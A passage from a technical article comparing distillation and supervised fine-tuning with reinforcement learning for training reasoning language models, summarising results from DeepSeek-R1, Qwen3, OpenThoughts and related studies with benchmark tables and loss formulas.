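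### Copying a model trained by reinforcement learning

In distillation, the model that supplies the examples is called the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1 and gave them no reinforcement learning. To see whether a smaller model could have got as far without a teacher, the company also trained Qwen2.5-32B with RLVR for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. These are the single-attempt scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, in percent:

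| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B after RLVR | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B after imitating R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 (671 billion parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Here imitation leads instead, by 25.6 points on AIME 2024 and 17.0 on LiveCodeBench. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the AIME difference is at most about 12 points with 30 problems, and imitation leads on all four tests.

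The result supports the view that good demonstrations work at least as well as reinforcement learning, but only for a model that has a stronger one to copy. R1 is 20 times as large as the student, and the two runs used different training problems. DeepSeek's researchers call distillation economical and effective, but say that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

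A small model gains more from a teacher partly because it can learn from problems it would never solve itself, as *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) notes. The teacher's signal is also denser. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the information in one reward per answer with that in a target for every token. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of its attempts, learning whether one attempt succeeded provides 0.47 bits of information on average, however long the answer is. A teacher's solution of several thousand tokens provides several thousand targets, although the student would have chosen many of those tokens anyway.

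The student's learning may still be shallow. *RLKD* (2025) cites studies in which distilled models seem limited to "rigid imitation" of a teacher's text, and proposes rewarding the student for matching the structure of the teacher's reasoning instead. But Yue and colleagues found wider coverage after distillation, which is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because a student that had only memorised phrases would be unlikely to solve more new problems.

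### How many examples it takes

Training on a few dozen solutions can change a large base model considerably. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They tested it on 256 problems from the school competitions AIME and HMMT. After training on 20 solutions, the model solved 17.1 percent of the problems in a single attempt, and after 50 it solved 19.3 percent. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, a mathematics model more than twice as large that doesn't write long reasoning, solved 11.7 percent.

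Du and colleagues attribute the gain to a change in how the model approaches problems rather than to new knowledge, because twenty solutions can hardly teach much mathematics. If they are right, imitation can bring out solutions the base model could already produce, which is what some researchers think RLVR mainly does. The effect did not appear in Qwen2.5-7B or Qwen2.5-14B, which scored about the same as the 72-billion-parameter model or worse after training on the same data.

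Other projects trained models on about 1,000 hand-picked problems. Du and colleagues cite s1-32B, which was trained on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27 percent. LIMO ("Less is more for reasoning") took the same approach with a similar number of problems.

DeepSeek's pipeline includes a similar test on a much larger model. R1-Dev1, the model after a first round of SFT on a few thousand examples derived from R1-Zero's answers, scored 59.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9 percent. DeepSeek's researchers describe this as a partial decline and attribute it to the small number of examples. But the base model scored only 15.6 percent, so imitation recovered 43.4 of the 62.3 points that reinforcement learning had added, or 70 percent. On LiveCodeBench, R1-Dev1 scored higher than R1-Zero, at 57.5 percent compared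 with 50.0.

Smaller student models seem to need far more examples. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) describes four generations of 7-billion-parameter models trained on reasoning traces. The first, trained on 17,000 examples, scored 14.3 percent on AIME 2024, close to the 12.3 percent that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. The next three scored 29.3 percent with 114,000 examples, 60.7 percent with about a million and 69.0 percent with 1.2 million. The last gain came more from better data selection than from the additional examples.

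To find that choice, Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments. In each, they changed one step in the preparation of the data, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 31,600 examples and measured the result in mathematics, coding and science. Some common assumptions failed:

- A stronger model was not a better teacher. R1 beats QwQ-32B, the finished version of Alibaba's reasoning model, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian university entrance problems. Yet students of QwQ-32B scored 1.9 points higher on average than students of R1 when the experiment varied the teacher for coding, and 2.6 points higher when it varied the teacher for mathematics.
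- Removing doubtful answers brought no significant benefit. In mathematics, students averaged 41.6 percent when the researchers discarded answers at random and 40.0 percent when a GPT model selected the answers it judged correct.
- One or two good sources of questions worked better than 8 or 16.
- Sixteen different answers to each question made it possible to enlarge a data set 16-fold without new questions.

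The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 percent over 12 tests. Two models of the same size that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, AceReason and Skywork-OR1, averaged 52.9 and 51.6. Both of those models also relied on imitation, because they started from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student, which averaged 42.9. Reinforcement learning therefore added 9 to 10 points to a distilled model, while a better set of traces produced a model 12 points ahead of the student. Part of that 12-point lead may come from a low measurement of the student, which Guha and colleagues give 33.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, whereas DeepSeek reports 49.1.

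According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), reinforcement learning from a base model typically uses thousands of steps and tens of thousands of problems, often chosen to match the model's ability. For distillation, the paper used one teacher's unfiltered solutions to problems from one source. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) still describes SFT on a strong teacher's traces as enough for smaller models to get competitive results.

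### Correcting the student's own text

SFT on a teacher's solutions has a weakness. The student learns how to continue the teacher's text, but in a test it has to continue its own, including its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write the answer. The teacher then supplies its probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A common form minimises

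$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where π_θ is the student, π_T the teacher, x the problem and y the student's answer. The text comes from the model in training, as in RLVR, but no program checks whether the answer is right. The student is still imitating.

Alibaba's researchers compared this method with reinforcement learning from the same starting point, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from its teachers' written answers. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives these results, in percent except for the cost:

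| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | – |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gained more on every test with a tenth of the computation. When allowed 64 attempts, the distilled model also solved one more problem in each year's AIME than it had before distillation, a difference too small to mean much. The 1,800 hours exclude the computation used to train the teacher. The teacher only has to be trained once, and each further student then takes little computation.

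Most of the student's ability came from ordinary distillation, the earlier imitation of written answers. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) reports a score of 5.2 percent on AIME 2024 for the base model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The tests used different settings, but on these figures ordinary distillation supplied about 50 of the 69 points between the base model and the final student, and on-policy distillation added the other 19.

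The method also works between small models. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned from a 4-billion-parameter model. Its mathematics score rose from 11.7 percent to 27.9 percent after 75 steps and 30.1 percent after 250.

### Whether a student has passed its teacher

If a model trained by imitation can be no better than its source, no student should score clearly higher than its teacher. Several comparisons within the Qwen3 family test this. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B were trained with reinforcement learning and served as teachers, while the smaller models learned only by distillation. The ZebraLogic and AutoLogi benchmarks consist of logic puzzles.

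| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic | AutoLogi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (student) | 76.0 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (student) | 79.3 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 88.5 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (student) | 80.4 | 70.9 | 62.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3-32B (teacher) | 81.4 | 72.9 | 65.7 | 88.8 | 87.3 |
| Qwen3-235B (teacher) | 85.7 | 81.5 | 70.7 | 80.3 | 89.0 |

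No student beats either teacher in mathematics or coding. Qwen3-30B-A3B beats both on ZebraLogic, and the two smaller students beat both on AutoLogi, though they lead the better teacher by less than a point. OpenThinker3-7B also scores well below QwQ-32B on AIME 2025, at 53.3 percent against 69.5. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and the other students are much smaller than their teachers. The students' lower scores may therefore reflect their size rather than a limit on imitation.

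DeepSeek's pipeline includes a student as large as its teacher. R1-Dev3, the model after the second round of SFT, was fine-tuned on correct answers from R1-Dev2, the model after the first round of reinforcement learning. If R1-Dev3 started again from the base model, as both DeepSeek's training settings and *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* indicate, it was trained without reinforcement learning.

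| Test | R1-Dev2 (teacher) | R1-Dev3 (student) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 95.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 70.7 | 71.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 63.5 | 64.6 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1687 | 1746 |

The student is slightly ahead of its teacher on four of the five tests, but a 4-point difference on 30 AIME problems is well within chance, so it has not clearly passed the teacher. The gap between a reinforcement-trained model and its imitator can be close to zero when the two are the same size.

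Models have clearly surpassed the model they imitate only after further reinforcement learning. Qwen3-235B began its post-training with a small amount of SFT on filtered answers from QwQ-32B, which scores 79.5 percent on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems then raised Qwen3-235B's score from 70.1 to 85.1 percent in 170 steps. The developers deliberately kept the SFT stage short, so imitation could have achieved more than 70.1 percent.

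### Reasoning written by people and by ordinary models

Every student so far learned from a model that had been rewarded for correct answers, directly or through its own teacher. A system built on imitation alone would need another source. Du and colleagues tried two. They asked volunteers with experience in mathematics competitions to write out their reasoning on 50 problems, and they had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, generate thousands of solutions to the same problems, keeping those with the correct answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on each set:

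| Source of the examples | Number | Average length (tokens) | One attempt (%) | Majority of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, correct answers | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 | 33.6 |
| Reasoning model, wrong answers | 50 | 3,303 | 21.2 | 33.6 |
| Ordinary model | 4,953 | 1,214 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary model, with checks added | 4,953 | 1,345 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| People, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
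| People, fourth version | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| People, fourth version, edited by a model | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| No training, 20 examples in the prompt | – | – | 5.4 | 13.3 |

Training on the human solutions worked no better than putting 20 worked examples in the base model's prompt. Training on about 5,000 solutions from the ordinary model raised the student only to the level of Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, far below what 50 solutions from the reasoning model achieved. Length can't explain much of this difference, because the student still solved 19.7 percent of the problems when Du and colleagues chose shorter solutions from the reasoning model, averaging 2,421 tokens.

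DeepSeek's researchers suggest that human solutions work poorly as training examples because they often omit explicit reflection and verification. The volunteers' later drafts tested a similar idea. The second version marked dead ends with headings such as "But wait...", the third added simple special cases, and the fourth put the steps in the order a person might discover them. None of these changes helped. Removing the ten most common phrases of this sort from the reasoning model's solutions lowered the student's score only slightly, from 19.3 to 18.7 percent, so the presence of particular phrases does not explain why these traces are effective.

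Du and colleagues suspect that the human examples were hard to learn from because they mixed several people's styles. *Shape of Thought* (2025) proposes a related explanation, that examples work better when they resemble text the student model might have written. In its experiments, traces written by a model improved a student more than correct human ones, even when the model's final answers were wrong. Paraphrasing the human solutions to resemble model output also raised the scores. This explanation fits Du's experiment, in which the score rose from 4.5 to 10.0 percent after a language model edited the human solutions.

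It might also explain QwQ-32B's success as a teacher, since QwQ-32B and the Qwen student come from the same company, although Guha and colleagues did not test this. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models learned more from traces they had generated themselves than from R1's. However, the models it tested had already been distilled from R1, so their own traces were partly derived from R1's.

### Whether human examples cap performance

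*DeepSeek-R1* makes the stronger claim that training a model to replicate human thought inherently caps its performance at the level of the examples. The main evidence is indirect. R1-Zero scored far higher than DeepSeek-V3 without any worked solutions after pretraining. DeepSeek's researchers also report that models trained on the outputs of a good teacher model consistently outperform models trained directly on human-written data.

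Both observations show that models learn less from ordinary demonstrations than from reinforcement learning or its products, but neither shows that imitation is capped at the ability of the people imitated. Showing a cap would require training on more and more human reasoning and finding that scores level off near the writers' ability. In Du's experiment, experienced competitors worked through all 50 problems, but a model trained on their solutions solved only about 5 percent of a comparable test. The model finished so far below the competitors' level that the experiment cannot show whether scores would level off there.

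Fifty solutions are also very few compared with the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its student models. The comparison is fair because the reasoning model's traces worked at this small scale, but human-written solutions might still work with 50,000 examples. Writing that many would take a lot of work, since the volunteers needed four rounds to produce 50.

### The model's own correct answers

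With rejection sampling, a model generates its own training examples. STaR, which *DeepSeek-R1* mentions as a forerunner, repeats the cycle of generating, filtering and fine-tuning with the improved model, and the later methods ReST-EM and RAFT build on the same loop. These methods can be classed as imitation, because the model is trained to reproduce the examples, or as reinforcement learning, because the examples are selected using a reward.

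A short calculation shows how much depends on the reward. Let p(x) be the probability that the model solves problem x, and r the reward, 1 for a correct answer y and 0 for a wrong one. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises a quantity fastest. If the model trains on its own fresh answers, the average update without and with the filter is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla p(x)$$

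When a model is fine-tuned on its own answers without filtering them for correctness, the updates cancel out on average. With the filter, the average update raises the probability of a correct answer, as in RLVR, so all of the useful information comes from the reward. With a strong teacher, however, Guha and colleagues gained nothing from filtering, and Du and colleagues got equally good results from wrong answers, because the teacher's text already carries the effect of the rewards in its own training.

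GRPO also lowers the probability of wrong answers, but this does not change the average direction of the first update on a problem. Subtracting the group's mean reward mainly makes the update less noisy, and dividing by the standard deviation changes its size. SFT and RLVR start to differ when SFT trains for many steps on a stored batch of answers, because RLVR keeps drawing new answers from the updated model. A perfect fit to the stored answers would reproduce the original model's distribution restricted to correct solutions. If the model solved a problem 10 percent of the time and produced one particular solution 2 percent of the time, that solution's probability would rise to 20 percent. One round of SFT on stored answers can therefore only make existing solutions to the training problems more likely, though the model may generalise to other problems and find new solutions there in the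 next round.

After the reasoning-focused reinforcement learning of Qwen3-32B, Alibaba fine-tuned the model on answers filtered in this way to teach it to answer without long reasoning when asked, while preserving its reasoning ability. Its score fell from 83.8 to 81.9 percent on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 67.2 on LiveCodeBench. The SFT stage largely preserved the gains from reinforcement learning but did not add to them. Because the stage also trained the model on many unrelated tasks, it is not a fair test of how far repeated filtering could improve reasoning.

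### A base model from before o1

Pretraining is also imitation, which complicates the experiments with newer base models because the pretraining text may already contain the kind of reasoning that RLVR is supposed to produce. DeepSeek's researchers say that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a significant volume of reasoning traces, which helped it generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Its data ended before o1 appeared, so those traces came from people and ordinary models. Since then, R1 and QwQ have shown their reasoning to users, and projects such as OpenThoughts have published more than a million traces at a time. Any recent collection of web text is likely to include some of these traces, and a base model trained on them begins to imitate reinforcement-trained models before post-training.

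To avoid this, DeepSeek repeated its experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024. After about 10,000 steps of RLVR, the model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024 and 18.1 percent on AIME 2025. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 7.9 and 4.6 percent. The gap is about 14 points in both years. The standard error over all 60 problems is at most about 6 points, so the gap is probably real.

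This is the cleanest evidence that reinforcement learning can beat ordinary post-training without using the output of earlier reasoning models. It also shows how much a small model gains from a teacher. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output scored 55.5 percent on AIME 2024, two and a half times as high, though it started from the newer Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### What an imitation-only system could draw on

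A developer who trains a model to imitate a reinforcement-trained teacher, instead of using reinforcement learning, can get most of the teacher's ability, and perhaps all of it if the two models are the same size. The student still depends on someone else's reinforcement learning, and so far students have needed a better teacher, or reinforcement learning of their own, to improve much further. Cohen and Hutter argue that imitators of humans are safer than agents trained on long-term rewards. Their argument doesn't cover a student of R1, because R1 is itself a reward-trained model. The student's test scores also don't show which of R1's other tendencies it has inherited along with its mathematical ability.

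Training a model on its own filtered answers requires no teacher, but the filter still acts as a reward. A rule that banned RLVR but allowed repeated rejection sampling would therefore still permit optimising for correct answers.

The measured gap is wide when the imitated reasoning comes from people or from models without outcome training, but the evidence consists of small experiments and comparisons with ordinary post-training. Nobody has yet trained a large model on hundreds of thousands of carefully written human reasoning traces. Such a test would also need a base model whose training data contains no machine-written reasoning, and these are becoming harder to find.

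## Supervised and reinforcement training on the same problems

When DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with imitation of R1, its two 32-billion-parameter models had the same base but practised on different problems. Other experiments fix both the starting model and the problems. Write M for the starting model and S for the score on a test. The difference between the methods is then

$$\Delta_{\text{method}}=S\big(\text{RLVR}(M)\big)-S\big(\text{SFT}(M)\big)$$

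with the same training problems in both terms. A negative value means that imitation wins. Most developers use both methods in sequence, so they also need to know what a reinforcement learning stage adds to a model that has already had SFT:

$$\Delta_{\text{stage}}=S\big(\text{RLVR}(\text{SFT}(M))\big)-S\big(\text{SFT}(M)\big)$$

Reinforcement learning may do worse than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when both start from the same model, and still improve a model that has already been through SFT.

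Even on the same problems, the difference between the methods still depends on who wrote the answers that SFT copies.

### Two comparisons with opposite results

In *DeReason*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two collections of mostly scientific questions, WebInstruct-Verified and Webscale-RL. For SFT, they used answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model no larger than the one being trained, to avoid examples from a much stronger source. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO and had a language model check the answers, since a simple program often cannot compare free-text answers in science.

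The table also includes a combined method, explained below. MMLU-Pro consists of ten-choice questions on many subjects, and BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) of difficult reasoning tasks. Scores are percentages.

| Training | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | BBEH | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct, GRPO | 62.8 | 42.9 | 12.2 | 20.0 | 15.4 | 80.6 |
| WebInstruct, SFT | 68.6 | 46.8 | 13.5 | 22.0 | 17.6 | 82.6 |
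| WebInstruct, SFT then GRPO | 68.4 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 22.1 | 18.0 | 84.1 |
| Webscale, GRPO | 55.4 | 34.0 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 14.0 | 81.6 |
| Webscale, SFT | 60.7 | 39.2 | 13.4 | 26.3 | 23.3 | 87.5 |
| Webscale, SFT then GRPO | 60.3 | 43.7 | 15.7 | 27.7 | 20.7 | 88.1 |

SFT alone beat GRPO alone on every test, by 1 to 6 points after training on WebInstruct and by 3 to 9 points after training on Webscale, though the AIME differences could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues argue that a small base model learns more from a worked solution than from noisy trial and error, especially when it lacks a fact such as a physics formula.

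Two features of the experiment also favour SFT. The SFT model wrote much longer answers. At the start of the later reinforcement learning stage, its best-scoring group of answers averaged about 4,200 tokens, compared with about 1,200 for the base model, so some of its lead may come from extra computation at test time. The SFT training answers also came from a successor to Qwen3-4B that was better than its size suggests. Alibaba trained the original Qwen3-4B to imitate larger models that had been through reinforcement learning, and the successor's answers probably benefit somewhat from that training.

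Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Soft-SVeRL*. They started from Cohere's Command R7B, which had already been through SFT in mathematics and coding. Their 56,339 training prompts contained explicit constraints, such as a length limit or a forbidden word. For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B judged whether the answer satisfied each item. The reward was the share of items satisfied, so it relied on a learned judge rather than an exact check. For SFT, they trained the model on answers from GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times as large as the judge.

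| Model | IFEval | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| After SFT | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |

Reinforcement learning also scored higher on AIME 2025. But its lead on IFEval, the only test of the skill that both methods trained, is weak evidence. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, as large as the lead. The 6-point lead on MATH-500 is nearly three standard errors, but the training prompts contained no mathematics, so this result mainly shows that SFT damaged an ability the model already had. It is less clear that reinforcement learning improved the model's mathematics, because a version trained with exact, rule-based rewards stayed at 87.8 percent.

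### Why the results differ

The starting models had different amounts to learn. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 26.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, barely above chance on four-choice questions, whereas Command R7B already scored 73.9 percent on IFEval. A model can satisfy a length limit by chance, but it is much less likely to produce a physics formula it has never learned. The domain therefore favored SFT in the first experiment and reinforcement learning in the second.

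The match between the source of the answers and the student may matter more to the conflict than the quality of the answers. Hu and colleagues used a source from the student's model family, while Dash and colleagues used one from another company. Quality alone doesn't explain the conflict, because SFT lost in the experiment with the larger and apparently stronger source.

Training length can also change which method leads. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and averaged its scores over six sets of mathematics problems. After 25 exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations), reinforcement learning had reached about 71.5 points and SFT 69.8. Reinforcement learning then levelled off, with an estimated limit of 74.3 points, while SFT kept improving and peaked at 76.9 after roughly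 1,000 exaFLOPs. The two methods did not train on the same problems. SFT used 889,000 of R1's solutions, and reinforcement learning used about 37,000 problems from that set because early trials on the full set gave worse results.

The same study shows how much a weak starting model can limit reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B scored 2.1 points before training, 3.0 after reinforcement learning alone, and 67.7 after SFT on the large set. Correct answers were probably too rare at the start to provide a useful signal for reinforcement learning.

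Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also compared the two methods on the same problems, training Qwen3-14B-Base with the same number of updates, batch size and answer limit under each. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, but results for general skills such as following instructions were mixed. The researchers did not match total computation, and they warn that GRPO's result depends on the design of the reward. Together, these experiments favour SFT when a base model has much to learn and good answers are available. The clearest advantage of reinforcement learning is that it better preserves skills the model already has.

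### What a reinforcement learning stage adds

The intermediate versions of R1 include both a large gain and a small one. *DeepSeek-R1* reports these scores on AIME 2024:

| Version | Latest training stage | Score (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | – |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 74.0 | +15.0 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | +4.1 |
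| R1 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning and general use | 79.8 | +1.7 |

The 4.1-point difference is between a teacher model and its student, since R1-Dev3 was apparently restarted from the base model and trained on R1-Dev2's answers. The first reinforcement learning stage added 15.0 points to a model with little SFT, while the last added 1.7 points to a model with extensive SFT. Reinforcement learning seems to have had less left to improve once SFT had transferred the results of the earlier stage.

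AIME alone understates the effect of the last stage of reinforcement learning. The 1.7-point gain on AIME is far too small to distinguish from chance, but the Codeforces rating rose from 1746 to 2029 in the same stage.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, directly tested what reinforcement training adds after supervised fine-tuning. They built a set of artificial tasks, each of which gives a model the settings and logs of a failed AI training job. The model must name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program checks each part and gives a score between 0 and 1, with partial credit.

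Both training runs started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used the same 1,200 tasks. The SFT run made two passes over the correct answers. The GRPO run lasted 60 steps, with 16 tasks per step and 8 sampled answers per task. One test set contained hard tasks, and another contained tasks with unfamiliar wording and variations.

| Test set | Starting model | GRPO only | SFT only | SFT then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
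| Hard, 200 tasks | 0.309 | 0.325 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| Unfamiliar variants, 241 tasks | 0.340 | 0.370 | 0.855 | 0.858 |

SFT added 51.9 points on the hard tasks, if the scores are read as percentages. Before the main run, Sagtani and Garg chose to examine the effect of the extra GRPO stage on tasks with calculations or interacting faults. GRPO added 0.22 points on the 180 hard tasks of this kind (95 percent interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the 168 unfamiliar ones (0.02 to 0.68). The second gain is probably real but too small to matter much in practice.

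### Errors that repeat

SFT left 17.2 points of possible improvement on the hard tasks, and GRPO achieved only about 1 percent of it. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the scores of the remaining flawed answers varied too little for GRPO to learn much from them. After SFT, 160 of the 200 hard tasks still had an imperfect average score. On 95 of them, three answers received the same score, usually because the model missed the same part each time. If all 8 answers in a training group score 0.75, every advantage is zero, as it is when all the answers are wrong.

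The explanation is plausible, but three matching answers do not show that eight would match. If one answer in ten departs from the model's usual score, three answers will all match that score about 73 percent of the time, but eight will do so only about 43 percent. The training answers were also sampled at a higher temperature than the test answers, which probably made them more varied, so GRPO may have had more signal than the test answers suggest. Sagtani and Garg call their account a hypothesis and propose testing it on tasks where a model's errors vary from one answer to the next.

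The reinforcement learning run was also very short. GRPO drew 16 tasks in each of 60 steps, for a total of 960, which is less than one pass through the 1,200 training tasks. By comparison, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. Sagtani and Garg used one small model, one random seed and a low learning rate, and the task generator supplied flawless answers for SFT. The experiment shows that good demonstrations can leave a short reinforcement learning run with little to add, but a longer run, a larger model or worse demonstrations could give a different result.

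Hu and colleagues found a larger gain by giving the two methods different parts of the training set. A language model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 5. SFT used the easier problems, and GRPO then used those rated 4 or 5, most of them in mathematics. Training on WebInstruct this way scored 50.0 percent on GPQA Diamond and 16.7 percent on BBEH, compared with 46.8 and 13.5 percent for SFT on all the problems. Scores on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, did not improve.

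They also tried a second round of SFT on the hard problems instead of GRPO. That model scored 45.6 percent on GPQA Diamond and 13.0 percent on BBEH, so extra practice on hard problems does not explain the gain. A model trained with GRPO on randomly chosen problems scored 47.8 and 15.8 percent, so much of the improvement on BBEH came from reinforcement learning itself, and choosing hard problems added a little more. The differences on GPQA Diamond are less certain because it has only 198 questions.

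### The best SFT score can be a poor starting point

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model with the best score after SFT remains the best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using SFT followed by GRPO, and averaged the results over seven mathematics tests. In the experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the SFT score explained only 43 percent of the variation in the final score.

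Mistral-NeMo-12B's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes through the same examples, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two. Training on the shortest solutions raised the SFT score faster than training on a random selection, but led to a lower score after reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so they are easy to learn but do less to prepare it for harder reasoning.

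More passes of SFT raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score before reinforcement learning but lowered its score afterwards. In some cases, the final score was well below that of reinforcement learning alone. This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who got better results from the same base model by doing SFT first. Their training sets covered much more science, where SFT could supply missing knowledge. The mathematics examples used by Kang and colleagues may have taught Qwen3 less that was new.

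They propose two better predictors than the SFT score. One is the model's loss on worked solutions it has not trained on. A rising loss means the model gives less probability to the steps in those solutions, even if its test score is still improving. The other is pass@k with many attempts, which may indicate the room for improvement better than the single-attempt score does.

Ding and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting an S-shaped curve to each reinforcement learning run to estimate the score it would approach. One version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.1 after SFT on 1,000 examples, and another reached the same score partway through training on 889,000 examples. The estimated limits after reinforcement learning were 76.5 for the first and 81.0 for the second.

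Longer SFT helped until the model began to overfit badly, though on some data slight overfitting did no harm. On a set of 102,000 easier examples, the estimated limit was 78.8 after 59 exaFLOPs of SFT and 74.4 after 336, although the SFT scores differed by less than a point. Ding and colleagues recommend starting reinforcement learning when the loss on unseen solutions is within 2 percent of its minimum.

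These limits are estimates of scores that no model reached. On the largest data set, the estimate after 35 exaFLOPs of SFT was 82.5, higher than at the next several checkpoints, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring checkpoints probably mean little. The advantage of the large data set over the 1,000 examples is more convincing because it persists throughout training. The gain from a reinforcement learning stage therefore depends on which SFT checkpoint it starts from, and a small gain may reflect a poor starting point.

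### Keeping old skills and gaining new ones

If the starting model was already good at a task outside the training domain, a change in its score shows how well it retained that skill. If it was poor at the task, an increase shows that something it learned in training carries over. Claims that reinforcement learning generalises better than SFT often combine these two results.

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on arithmetic and navigation tasks, then changed the tasks' rules or appearance. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct outcomes transferred to the new versions better than SFT did. This tests whether a model has gained a general skill, because a model that has only learned the old rules will fail under the new ones.

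*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger change of domain by training models on mathematics and measuring their performance in other subjects. Reinforcement learning transferred more widely and preserved existing abilities better than SFT, which brought limited gains outside mathematics. A single average over the other subjects would not show how much of reinforcement learning's advantage came from wider transfer and how much from better preservation.

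*RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), links a model's forgetting of old skills to how far training moves its probabilities on the new task. It argues that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. This is partly because the model practises on answers it already gives, and partly because the reward does not force it to copy a particular writer's choices.

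Cheng and colleagues' two-step model of problem solving gives a similar result, because SFT in that model favours only the demonstrated strategies, while reinforcement learning favours every strategy that works on the training problems. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 30 percent of the time, by method B 10 percent of the time, and otherwise fails. With a very weak KL penalty, reinforcement learning would move it towards 75 percent A and 25 percent B, keeping the original 3-to-1 ratio. SFT on a teacher that always uses B would move it towards 100 percent B.

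The KL divergence from the starting model measures the difference:

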